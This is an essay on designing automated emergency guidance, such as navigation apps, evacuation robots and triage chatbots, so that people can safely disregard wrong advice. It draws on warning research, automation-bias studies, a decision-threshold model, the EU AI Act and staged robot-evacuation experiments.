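# Designing AI guidance systems people can safely disregard in emergencies

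## How people respond to warnings and to automated advice

Suppose a driver is leaving a town because a wildfire is burning somewhere to the north. The navigation app on her phone directs her to turn left at the next junction. She looks left and sees smoke over the road, and a pickup that made the turn ahead of her is coming back.

The app is a guidance system, meaning any automated source that gives people instructions, or information about what is happening, while they must act in an emergency. The category also includes robots and electronic signs that point toward an exit, phone alerts, route planners, cockpit aids that direct a pilot to climb or descend, and the triage tools and chatbots that people ask whether a chest pain can wait until morning. Any of these can be wrong. The driver over-follows if she obeys the app and turns left into the fire when she had a better option. She under-follows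 if she rejects the app's route because of smoke that has only drifted across a usable road, and loses twenty minutes looking for another.

A phone that gives directions during a wildfire falls under two fields of research, public warnings and automation. Researchers have studied public warnings for decades, mostly to explain why people act late on correct messages. Much of the research on automation, which grew up around cockpits, ships and control rooms, is about why operators went along with machines that were wrong.

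### The stages between a warning and an action

The standard account of the driver's thinking comes from disaster research. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on studies of floods, hurricanes, eruptions, earthquakes and nuclear accidents to describe the stages people typically pass through before they protect themselves. The process starts with environmental cues, social cues and warnings. Environmental cues are the sights, sounds and smells of the hazard, social cues come from watching what other people do, and warnings are messages sent by a source through some channel. For the driver, these are the smoke, the returning pickup and the app.

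Hazards differ in how clear their cues are. A funnel cloud is hard to mistake for anything else. The sea drawing back before a tsunami is easier to misread, and radiation gives no sensory sign, so people near a leak have only the warning message to go on. *How IoT Enables the Protective Action Decision Model (PADM)* classes readings from networked air-quality sensors as a new sort of environmental cue that reveals hazards people cannot yet see. That seems reasonable, but unlike smoke seen through a windscreen, a reading reaches its user through a device that can fail.

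People must then receive the information, pay attention to it and understand it. Lindell and Perry regard these steps as largely automatic, but warnings can fail at them. Tornado warnings on an English-language radio station did not reach the people of Saragosa, Texas, who listened to Spanish-language stations. Many people who hear a word like "millirem" do not know what it means.

The information people take in from a warning shapes how they see the threat, the actions open to them and the parties involved, including whoever sent it. They judge the threat mainly by what it could do to them personally. They judge an action by whether it would work and how much money, time, effort and skill it takes, and a source by its expertise, trustworthiness and responsibility for protecting them. Much of the evidence on actions and sources comes from slow decisions, such as whether to prepare a house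 for earthquakes, so it may not fully apply to someone choosing which way to go at a junction.

Only after this do people reach the decision proper, which Lindell and Perry divide into five stages, each with its own question.

| Stage | What the person has to settle | The driver's version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | Is that smoke from this fire, or haze from miles away? |
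| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Could the fire reach the road while I am on it? |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | Turn left, go straight on, or turn back |
| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | The app's route is shorter; the main road is slow but looks clear |
| Protective action implementation | Do I have to act now? | Turn, or pull over and look first |

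People who cannot give a clear yes or no at one of these stages look for more information if they think there is time. They work out what they need to know, who could tell them, and whether they need it now. In sudden disasters, people very often check a warning with a different source through a different channel, then return to the start of the process with what they have learned. Even after firmly deciding what to do, they can be unable to do it because they have no car or safe road, or because part of the family is somewhere else.

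Few people go through every stage in order. Lindell and Perry allow that an extremely credible or powerful source might get people to obey an evacuation order immediately and without question, even without an explanation. When a message from another source neglects a stage, it leaves some ambiguity, and people spend time resolving it, sometimes until it is too late to act. An app that has found the fastest way to work every morning for three years may well be credible enough for its user to follow it without question, even though those commutes did not test its guidance near a fire.

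The model has limits. Lindell and Perry concede that it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to take protective action. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* describes the model as deliberately general about how people seek, avoid and verify information. Researchers also usually apply it to emergency managers warning a large population. Phones that instruct drivers individually, and may give them different instructions, are a newer case.

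### Why the usual failure is delay, not panic

Between receiving a warning and acting on it, people seek confirmation, watch others and talk, which warning researchers call milling. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, concludes that milling occurs whatever the hazard, source or delivery technology. Alerts now reach people through phones, household appliances and vehicles, but *The Legacy of Dennis S. Mileti* observes that people still often mill to confirm the message. *Wireless Emergency Alert messages* reports that when a shooting and an explosion were simulated on a college campus, only about one in five people who received the alert took protective action immediately.

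Fire engineers measure the same gap in buildings. They call it pre-movement or pre-evacuation time, and it runs from the alarm or other first cue to the first deliberate movement toward safety. Lovreglio, Kuligowski and colleagues, in *A Pre-Evacuation Database for Use in Egress Simulations*, compiled these times for 13,591 people in 103 drills and 9 real fires. Average times in the office drills ranged from about 28 seconds to just under three minutes. Two groups of occupants averaged 11 and 28 minutes in the 1993 World Trade Center evacuation, and the 536 people sampled from one high-rise hotel fire averaged 74 minutes.

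The database also lists no alarm for the World Trade Center groups or for the hotel, so the comparison mixes the effect of a real fire with the effect of having no alarm. Those figures therefore don't prove that drills underestimate how long people take in a real fire. Some Canadian apartment drills help to separate the two effects. Residents took between one and a half and three and a half minutes on average where the alarm worked properly, but eight and ten minutes in two buildings where it performed poorly. There was no fire in those drills, so a poor alarm alone seems able to cause a long delay.

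Lindell and Perry, summarizing the disaster literature, write that people rarely panic, and that poor responses come more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking. People instead hold on to the idea that things are normal. Many people under hurricane warnings wait until the last minute to leave, then find that bad weather and heavy traffic have slowed the roads. Others have sound reasons to wait. The National Academies found that people hold off until the immediate family is together, and that households with children or pets are slower to leave.

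The best-studied case is the evacuation of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, analyzed telephone interviews and found that people took longer to start leaving if they saw more signs of the disaster, thought it more serious or went looking for information. One plausible explanation is that alarming sights give people more to make sense of and more to do before they leave. Kuligowski (2012), in *Theory Building*, used 245 face-to-face interviews and found that what people did before leaving depended on how they interpreted events, including their sense of the risk and of their responsibility for others. Both studies could interview only survivors.

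Panic is rare, so designers of guidance systems lose the usual excuse for telling people as little as possible. Milling, the habit of looking around and asking someone else before acting, delays people when a warning is right, so researchers have worked hard to shorten it. But when the guidance is wrong, milling may be people's only way to catch the error.

### What a warning has to contain

Research on shortening the delay has converged on five things a warning should include: its source, the hazard and its possible effects, the places in danger, the time by which people should act, and the action to take. The National Academies credit this list to a 1990 review by Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and it has changed little since. Sutton and Kuligowski (2019), in *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels*, adapted this research to phone alerts and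 tweets, arguing that engineers had built those channels to technical requirements and had largely overlooked what people under threat need to know. They warn that people who lack the right information fill the gaps themselves. Slides by Sutton (2025) add practical advice, such as describing the danger area by familiar landmarks and using local sources that people already trust.

A complete message for the wildfire might read, "County Sheriff: A fast-moving wildfire could reach Mill Road by 6 pm and block it. If you are north of the river, leave now by Highway 9." The app's instruction to turn left contains only the action.

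Official alerts are often incomplete too. Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, coded 6,080 alerts that American authorities sent to phones between 2012 and 2022, and found all five parts in only 8.5% of them. The source and the time were missing most often. The character limit explains some of this, since alerts with room for 360 characters were more often complete than those limited to 90.

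Complete warnings seem to help, although the evidence is more about what people think and intend than what they do. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, found that longer messages left people less inclined to search for confirmation. This is compatible with the World Trade Center finding that people who obtained more information took longer, because gathering information takes a search that a complete message can save. Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, tested alerts for five hazards, from blackouts to chemical releases. Messages written to a standard format produced better understanding, more belief and more confidence in one's ability to act than typical alerts did, even when the typical alert contained all five parts, so wording and order matter too. In a further experiment, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues,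 in *Content Mapping*, removed one part at a time from warnings about a wildfire and a chemical release. How much this weakened the warning depended on both the missing part and the hazard, which is evidence against any fixed rule about which part a designer can drop to save space.

The advice on style is harder to apply to automated guidance. The National Academies report strong evidence for warnings that are clear, specific, accurate, consistent and certain, and they cite a recommendation to speak with certainty even where the facts, or the right protective action, are ambiguous. They also report that people may disregard a message if they suspect they are not getting the whole truth. A human official can follow both points by saying that nobody knows which streets will burn, but that everyone north of the river should leave now. The official can be firm about leaving because someone has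 weighed the doubts and decided. A route planner that gives every instruction in the same confident tone, regardless of the state of its data, sounds just as firm even when no one has made that judgment.

The five parts also help people check a message, because they can compare its reasons with what they see. Warning researchers seldom stress this use. An arrow alone gives the driver nothing to check. If the app had also told her that it chose the left turn because Highway 9 was closed, she would have had grounds to doubt it if she could see traffic moving there.

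### Automation bias and well-placed trust

People who fail to make such comparisons have long been a concern in aviation and medicine. Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice instead of looking for and weighing other information. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes the usual definition, by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which separates two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong instruction, as the driver would by turning into the fire, or as volunteers did when they followed a faulty robot in a staged evacuation. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as the driver would by staying on a burning road because the map showed no closure.

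Errors of omission are less visible than errors of commission, and arguably harder to design against, because there is no bad instruction for anyone to question. People who have come to assume they are safe unless they hear an alert can be misled when the system fails to send one.

People may also correct an algorithm's individual errors without noticing that it is biased. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave 260 people a simulated hiring task with algorithmic scores for the applicants. People who saw biased scores changed more of them than people who saw unbiased scores, although about 60% of those who saw biased scores did not notice the bias when asked. Hiring is very different from responding to a fire, and it gives people far more chance to review a decision.

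Automation researchers distinguish misuse, which is relying on a system for a job it cannot do, from disuse, which is rejecting a system that can do the job. Telling people to be more suspicious of machines would reduce misuse but increase disuse. Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation*, opens with examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They want designers to aim for trust that matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's ability is overtrust, which invites misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which invites disuse.

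Lee and See also want trust to rise and fall with the system's ability, not just match it on average, and to attach to particular functions as well as to the machine as a whole. The driver's trust in her app might be right for an ordinary day. But if the app learns of road closures only after a delay, its ability drops sharply near a moving fire, and her trust needs to drop with it. She might still sensibly rely on the map to show which roads exist while doubting the app's choice of route.

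Trust alone does not determine whether a person follows automated advice. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, with workload, self-confidence and available time affecting whether one leads to the other. A driver who doubts the app may still follow its instruction to turn left because the car behind is close and she has no other route in mind.

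## What it means for advice to be safe to disregard

A driver in that position gains nothing from doubting her app. She could safely disregard its advice only if she noticed that it might be wrong, had another option, had time to take that option, and would lose little if the advice was right.

### Four conditions

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. For example, people have trouble noticing bad advice when they can't see or smell the hazard. Suppose a nuclear plant is leaking and an app directs residents to a bus stop under the plume. Another stop is just as close, has a bus every few minutes, and is clear of the plume. Residents who chose that stop would escape in time, and would have lost nothing even if the app had been right, but they have no reason to choose it.

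Sometimes people have no alternative to the advice they are given. For example, a village at the head of a valley may have only one road out, with smoke hanging over it. Drivers told to take the road can see the smoke, and the fire is an hour away, so they could pause with little added risk. But with no second road and no open ground to wait on, they can't act on their doubts about the advice.

In a road tunnel, people may run out of time to disregard advice. For example, a lit arrow directs people on foot past a side door and toward the far end, and a hundred meters later they see smoke ahead. The side door was a good exit, and using it would have meant a short walk at worst, but the smoke is now moving faster than they can walk back. Pilots have even less time in a near-collision between aircraft, and they must follow the cockpit advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

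The last condition is that disregarding the advice must do little harm even if the advice was right. Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot whether he can wait until morning, and it advises him to call an ambulance. He suspects that it gives everyone the same answer. He can disregard it immediately and stay at home, but if the advice was right, staying at home may kill him. Had the chatbot advised him to wait, he could have gone to the hospital anyway and, at worst, lost a night and had a bill to pay. Whether advice is safe to disregard therefore depends on the particular instruction and situation, so a designer cannot certify a whole product as safe to disregard.

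Designers control some of what makes advice safe to disregard. If an app announces a turn two kilometers ahead instead of fifty meters ahead, the driver has time to refuse, even though the directions are no more accurate. A second staircase gives people who doubt an exit sign another way out, and no software can make up for the lack of one.

### Off switches, disclaimers and low trust

An off switch gives a person control over the machine but does not give them another route. A driver who closes her navigation app still needs a road to take. People in a smoky corridor cannot turn off an illuminated exit sign, but they do not need to if they can see another way out. Off switches matter most for machines that act by themselves, such as a system that locks doors, because guidance does harm only through the people who act on it.

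Disclaimers also do not make advice safe to disregard. A notice that routes may be inaccurate appears on every route, so it cannot help a driver tell whether hers is good. It may remind her that errors happen, but it does not give her another road or more time.

Low trust is the easiest of the three to confuse with advice being safe to disregard. A distrustful user disregards bad advice, but she also disregards good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that measured how people used AI advice. It distinguishes trust from reliance, as Lee and See do, and its standard is appropriate reliance, which means that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

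Appropriate reliance describes what people do with advice, while "safe to disregard" describes what the guidance and the surroundings allow them to do. A villager who judges every instruction perfectly still cannot escape if the only road is on fire. The standard of appropriate reliance also sorts advice into correct and incorrect without accounting for the harm of following incorrect advice or disregarding correct advice, and in an emergency those harms are rarely equal.

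### When a doubt is strong enough to act on

Let p be the probability that the advice is right. Let Cf be the extra harm, compared with the better choice, from following the advice when it is wrong, and Cd the extra harm from disregarding it when it is right. Both can be measured in any unit that puts danger and delay on one scale.

A person who follows the advice loses Cf with probability 1 − p, which is an expected loss of (1 − p) × Cf. A person who disregards it loses Cd with probability p, an expected loss of p × Cd. Following is better when the first of these sums is smaller than the second, and rearranging the inequality gives a threshold:

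p > Cf / (Cf + Cd)

If following wrong advice does as much harm as ignoring right advice, the threshold is one half, and people should follow any advice that is more likely right than wrong. The threshold rises toward one as wrong advice becomes deadlier to follow, and falls toward zero as right advice becomes deadlier to ignore.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the app's directions at the driver's junction are right 95% of the time. When they are right, she sees smoke on the advised road in 5% of cases, perhaps because it has drifted from somewhere else. When they are wrong, she sees smoke in 60% of cases. Out of 10,000 directions, 9,500 are right and 475 of those come with smoke, while 500 are wrong and 300 of those come with smoke. The app is therefore right in 475 of the 775 cases with smoke, so seeing smoke lowers the driver's p from 0.95 to about 0.61.

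So the app is still more likely right than wrong. Whether she should follow it depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the advised road would lead into the fire if wrong, and the alternative is only slower, Cf might be 8 and Cd 2. The threshold is then 0.8, and she should disregard the app. If the advised road would instead end at a roadblock where she can turn around, and the alternative passes close to the fire, Cf might be 2 and Cd 8. The threshold is then 0.2, and she should follow the app toward the smoke. The table lists her expected losses.

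| What the driver does on seeing smoke | Cf = 8, Cd = 2 | Cf = 2, Cd = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the app | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Disregards the app | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Checks first, then makes the right choice | The cost of the check | The cost of the check |

Drivers' losses depend heavily on whether they can tell good advice from bad. Using the same figures, if the wrong road leads into the fire, drivers who always follow the app lose a total of 4,000 over the 10,000 instructions. Drivers who disregard it only when they see smoke lose 2,550, and drivers who distrust it so much that they never follow it lose 19,000. A disclaimer has no effect on these losses unless it changes drivers' behavior, and then it pushes them toward never following the app, which leads to the largest loss.

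Drivers see no smoke in 200 of the 500 cases where the instruction is wrong. They have good reason to follow it, since a clear view of the road raises p to about 0.98. Their losses account for 1,600 of the 2,550, so most of the remaining harm comes from errors drivers could not see. A designer could reduce it by giving drivers another sign that the route is doubtful, such as the age of the road-closure data.

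The app's ordinary record also matters a great deal. If it is right 99% of the time, the same smoke lowers p only to 0.89, and the driver should follow it even when the wrong road leads into the fire. If it is right 80% of the time, as it might be when it receives road closures late, smoke lowers p to 0.25. But drivers learn an app's record from ordinary days. A driver who assumes the 99% accuracy she sees on her commute, at a junction where the app is right only 80% of the time, will turn into the fire even though her reasoning from that figure is correct.

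Under the rule, it can also be best to follow advice that is probably wrong. If p is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.2, the driver does best to follow the app, even though it will be wrong three times out of four. An experimenter who counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance would count each of those times as an error. Researchers studying emergency guidance need to record how much harm results from following wrong advice and from ignoring right advice before they call either one an error of judgment.

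People do not do this arithmetic during a fire, but designers can do some of it in advance, because they often know roughly how bad each mistake would be even when they do not know p. Users need clear signs of when to doubt an instruction if its threshold is high, but such signs will seldom change what they ought to do if it is very low.

### When it pays to check first

The driver may also be able to find out more before she chooses. She could pull over, ask the people in the returning pickup, or look at a live traffic camera. If the check settles the matter, her only loss is the danger and delay of checking. In the first version of the example, her best choice without a check is to disregard the app, at an expected loss of about 1.2, so checking is worthwhile only if the loss from it is smaller than that. In the version with the losses swapped, her best choice without a check is to follow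 the app, at an expected loss of about 0.8, so the loss from checking must be below 0.8.

A check is worth most when the decision is closest. With Cf at 8 and Cd at 2, the value of a perfect check peaks at 1.6 for a driver whose p is at the threshold of 0.8, and falls as p moves away in either direction. For a driver who sees no smoke, a check is worth at most about 0.2, because it is very unlikely to change her decision to follow the app.

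These values assume that the check is never wrong. If the people in the pickup are right nine times out of ten, asking them after seeing smoke is worth about 0.8, down from 1.2. A second navigation app that uses the same list of closed roads will usually repeat the first one's mistake, so checking it adds almost nothing, even if the agreement is reassuring. This is why the habit Lindell and Perry describe, of turning to a different source through a different channel, is sound.

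Milling, or checking advice before acting on it, gives people more information but delays their response. It is worthwhile when the check is quick and the advice is in real doubt, but not when water is already rising in the street. The consequences of delay can also change while people wait. A phone call that makes little difference at four o'clock can leave people with no alternative at half past, if that is when the other road closes.

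Designers can make an instruction quicker to check by including the reason for it, which a driver can often check at a glance instead of stopping to ask.

### The objection that most people respond too little

A serious objection to building guidance this way is that most people under threat do too little and act late. Inviting them to disregard the guidance will give them one more reason to stay put, and some of them will die as a result.

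Many people who hear an alarm assume it is false and do nothing, a problem Wagner (2021) emphasizes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, rescuers still found people at their desks six hours into the evacuation. Wagner, whose laboratory develops evacuation robots, wants them to be authoritative, with emergency lights, forceful gestures and commands, and to keep interactions short and avoid lengthy explanations. One of the laboratory's virtual experiments suggests how weak polite direction can be. When robots stood at fixed points and passed people from one to the next, only 27% of participants followed them, even though the robots had made no earlier mistake and no crowd was running the other way. When a single robot led people the whole distance, 75% followed.

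In the driver's example, suppose every driver used to obey the app, and its designers now teach drivers to disregard it when they see smoke. The total loss falls from 4,000 to 2,550. But the lesson may also make some drivers refuse the app's instructions when there is no smoke. If they refuse more than about 9% of those instructions, the lesson does more harm than good. A campaign that told people to be wary of machines could easily cause that many refusals.

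The objection is a good reason not to encourage general suspicion. It is a much weaker reason not to help people recognize particular errors, mainly because "leave" and "leave by this road" are separate instructions, and mistakes about them have very different consequences. A family that evacuates unnecessarily has usually lost a day, while a family that stays when it should have gone may lose everything, so the family should leave even if it strongly doubts the warning. With the choice of road, following bad advice is often more dangerous than rejecting good advice. The driver who rejects the left turn and takes Highway 9 is still evacuating, so she has not under-responded in the way that worries warning researchers. A system can tell people to leave as forcefully as Wagner wants and still show them what they need to question the route.

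This division does not suit every hazard. Wagner points out that a tornado or an active shooter can require people to shelter where they are. In those cases a mistaken order to leave could be fatal, so the threshold for that order is no longer low. Designers would have to work out the possible harms for each hazard. The division also depends on people distinguishing the two instructions under stress, which experiments would have to confirm.

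People are more likely to follow whatever they hear when it comes from an authority. Wagner recounts that on September 11, 2001, announcements over the World Trade Center's public address system told evacuees to return to their desks. He also acknowledges that people tend to follow evacuation robots that are broken or lost, and may even wait for a robot to turn up before they start to leave. The paper's first design principle is that an evacuation robot must do no harm, and that no robot is better than one that may add to the danger. A robot with an outdated map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists, so Wagner proposes regular testing, probably every year.

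Wagner's advice against long explanations is reasonable for a robot in a corridor, where people might stop to marvel at it, but a reason can be short. "Stairs B, stairs A are full of smoke" takes about two seconds to say. Wood and colleagues found that longer warnings left people less inclined to search for confirmation, which suggests that adding a reason could even shorten the delay, although their study dealt with intentions and official warnings, not robots.

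### When everyone leaves the advised route

The threshold rule doesn't account for other drivers making the same decision. If a thousand drivers see the same smoke and reason the same way, they all turn onto Highway 9, and it becomes more congested than each of them assumed. A road that can absorb 600 extra cars an hour takes ten minutes to clear 100 of them and three hours to clear 1,800.

The jam adds to each driver's loss whether or not the app was right. In the first version of the example, the expected loss was 1.2 for disregarding the app and 3.1 for following it. If traffic adds more than about 1.9 to the expected loss of taking the highway, the driver who sees smoke does better to follow the app. She cannot tell from the junction whether it will add that much, because that depends on how many people behind her are about to make the same choice.

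Crowds also affect which advice is right. Wagner regards choke points as a significant risk in evacuations and suggests that robots could direct people away from them to less crowded exits. This advice will look wrong to many of the people who get it. Somebody ten meters from a door sees no reason to walk to another one eighty meters away, but if everybody heads for the near door, it jams. Giving a reason would help here too, since people can often check whether the near exit is blocked by looking at it.

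None of this makes universal obedience safer. If an app gives a thousand drivers the same wrong instruction and they all follow it, they drive toward the fire and get stuck in a jam there. A few who turn back, like the driver of the pickup, may be the earliest warning the rest receive. But how much harm a refusal does depends on spare road capacity as well as individual judgment. If people are to be able to refuse a route, traffic engineers have to keep room on another one, and interface designers can spread the refusals by having the app offer two acceptable routes.

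### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act gives people a legal power to disregard AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, available on the European Commission's website, requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse the output." A separate item covers interrupting the system with a stop button or something similar, so the article treats disregarding a system's advice as distinct from switching the system off.

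Of the four conditions, Article 14's list covers noticing bad advice well, but it does not mention having another course of action, having time to take it, or the consequences of refusing good advice. An overseer who may override an output but has only four seconds and no alternative arguably has everything on the list. A regulator might infer the missing conditions from the requirement that oversight be effective or that oversight measures suit the context of use, but Article 14 does not state them explicitly.

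Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy by itself. An overseer who remembers that the system is wrong one time in twenty has a p of 0.95 for every output, good or bad, and is no better at picking out the bad ones. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the provision on related grounds, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce.

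The duty protects the public only indirectly. Article 14 aims to protect everyone's health, safety and fundamental rights, but the abilities it lists are for the overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the Act's term for organizations that use a high-risk system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Someone using a phone privately is not a deployer, because the definition, which the German engineering association VDE quotes, excludes personal non-professional use. Members of the public do have a right to be told by the deployer when a listed high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

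In an emergency call center where software ranks incoming calls by urgency, the call-taker must be able to overrule the ranking. Callers must be told that such a system is in use, but if the software ranks a caller's heart attack as minor, Article 14 provides no help in recognizing the error and no other way to get an ambulance.

Software of this kind falls within the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain the Act's entry on emergency services, which covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set dispatch priorities, and triage emergency patients. The Commission considers a tool that monitors calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency high-risk, even though a human call-taker makes the decision. It takes the same view of a chatbot that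 assesses how urgently a person contacting an emergency mental health service needs help. A triage system that counts as a medical device may instead come under the Act's rules for regulated products.

Much of the guidance that people get directly falls outside this entry. It excludes tools that only transcribe calls, and it covers models of wildfire spread only if their makers intend them to decide when or where to send responders. The European Commission's examples of covered systems include no apps that tell the public which road to take and no general chatbots that someone at home might ask about chest pain. Other parts of the Act might cover some of these products, but the emergency entry mainly concerns the people who send help, so it offers little protection to a driver deciding which road to take.

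The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set their start date as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including emergency calls and dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For machinery, which could include an evacuation robot, the Commission must now add AI requirements to the separate machinery rules. These requirements must reflect the Act's own, including Article 14, and are to apply by 2 August 2028.

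Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then and that the rest were still in development. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public call center that installs triage software in 2027, before the December date, could therefore run it unchanged for almost three years before Article 14 applies.

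## Why people followed faulty robots in staged evacuations

The ability to override a system protects people only if they use it. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which the university believed to be the first on trust in robots during an emergency. In a staged fire, almost all the volunteers followed a robot they were free to ignore, even though many of them had just watched it get lost or break down. But in online simulations by members of the same team, people trusted a robot less after it made mistakes.

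### The staged fire

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to follow a brightly colored robot to a conference room, where they would fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The researchers did not mention an emergency. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It took some volunteers straight to the conference room, but with others it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

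While each volunteer read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had entered through was marked with exit signs and lay in a different direction. All 26 volunteers in the main test followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

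The other 16 participants took part in small follow-up tests in which the robot failed more seriously. In some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed toward a dark room with furniture in the way during the staged fire. Computerworld (2016) reported that five people who had seen the robot break down still followed it, and that two obeyed when it pointed to the dark room.

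Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that 27 of the 29 people who saw the robot fail still followed it or stood beside it. That includes all 13 in the main test and 14 of the 16 in the follow-ups. The other two were probably in the dark-room test. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) quotes the researchers as finding that only errors during the emergency itself stopped people from following. Even then, most people in the dark-room test did not leave the way they had come in.

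The total number of followers is hard to interpret because it includes people who stood still. Someone who waits beside a robot in a smoky hallway may doubt that it is pointing the right way but not know what else to do.

The groups were also small. A result of 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 75%, and the follow-up groups were too small to give reliable rates. All 42 volunteers met a robot, so there was no comparison group of people evacuating without one. Georgia Tech notes that people in fires sometimes ignore nearby emergency exits in favor of a familiar entrance, so without a robot most volunteers would probably have gone back the way they came. If so, the robot changed many of their routes.

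The robot's advice in the main test may not have been wrong. It pointed to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come through, so people who followed it would have gotten out. The behavior of the 26 volunteers therefore shows that the robot's poor record did not put people off, which is not quite the same as showing that they over-followed it. The clearest cases of over-following are the few people who headed for the dark room.

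### The online mazes

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs, to find their way out of a virtual office building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. Depending on the group, the robot went straight to the exit, wandered around before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. It performed the same way in both rounds.

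In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the other, 129 people read that there was an emergency and that they would survive only if they got out in time. The table shows how many people followed the robot again after using it once.

| Experiment | What was at stake | Followed again after good guidance | Followed again after bad guidance |
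|---|---|---|---|
| Staged fire | Apparent physical danger | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Online maze with bonus | Up to $1 | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Online maze with emergency | Survival in the simulation | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |

In the online emergency, about half of the people who had received bad guidance stopped using the robot. Whether the robot had wandered or stopped in the wrong place made no clear difference. In the bonus experiment, many people kept using the robot after they stopped trusting it, and Robinette and colleagues concluded that small sums of money may be a poor substitute for danger in this kind of research.

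Small sample size does not easily explain the gap between the online emergency and the staged fire. If volunteers in the hallway had followed a faulty robot at the online rate of 31 in 60, the chance that all 13 would have done so is about 1 in 5,000.

### Why the results disagree

The robot failed at different tasks online and in the staged fire, but that difference does not seem to be enough to explain why many fewer people followed it online. Online, it failed to find an exit and then offered to find another one. In the staged fire, it had trouble finding a conference room, and a volunteer could reasonably think it might still know the fire exits. But the team also ran an online version in which the robot got lost on the way to a meeting before an emergency broke out, and Wagner and colleagues report that many fewer people followed it there too.

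A more promising explanation is how people came to the decision. Online, participants chose on screen whether they wanted the robot. They had already seen that people with a good robot typically survived, people with a bad one typically died, and about half of those without a robot survived, so they knew they had an alternative and roughly how good it was. In the hallway, the robot was already pointing and nobody asked the volunteers whether they wanted it, so they had to think of the alternative themselves.

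According to Wagner and colleagues, survey answers indicate that many volunteers never noticed the exit sign and focused almost entirely on the robot. The researchers question whether this was trust, because their definition of trust requires people to realize that they have a choice. This awareness also affects whether people can safely disregard guidance, since the volunteers had another way out but it could not help those who did not think of it.

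The online failures were also unusually easy to notice. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. When another robot kept bumping into a wall near the exit, participants did not understand that it had failed. The team discarded these versions, partly because the sessions took too long. The drop of about half therefore applies to failures that people could recognize fairly quickly and that had just made them lose the round. Most volunteers in the staged fire also recognized the robot's early mistake, but it had only taken them on a short detour.

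The timing of the robot's signals may also have mattered. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes a simulated office evacuation with 319 people, in which a robot that had made a mistake apologized, promised to do better or gave people another reason to trust it. Each of these could restore trust when the robot asked people to follow it again, but not immediately after the mistake. The robot in the hallway did not apologize, but it lit up and pointed just as the volunteers had to choose, which may have had a similar effect. This is worrying for designers because a well-timed message can restore trust in a system whose guidance has not improved.

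The team did not test these differences separately. The unprompted choice seems the most likely cause because it fits what volunteers said about the exit sign, but researchers would have to ask people the same question in a real hallway to confirm it.

### Authority, politeness and disbelief

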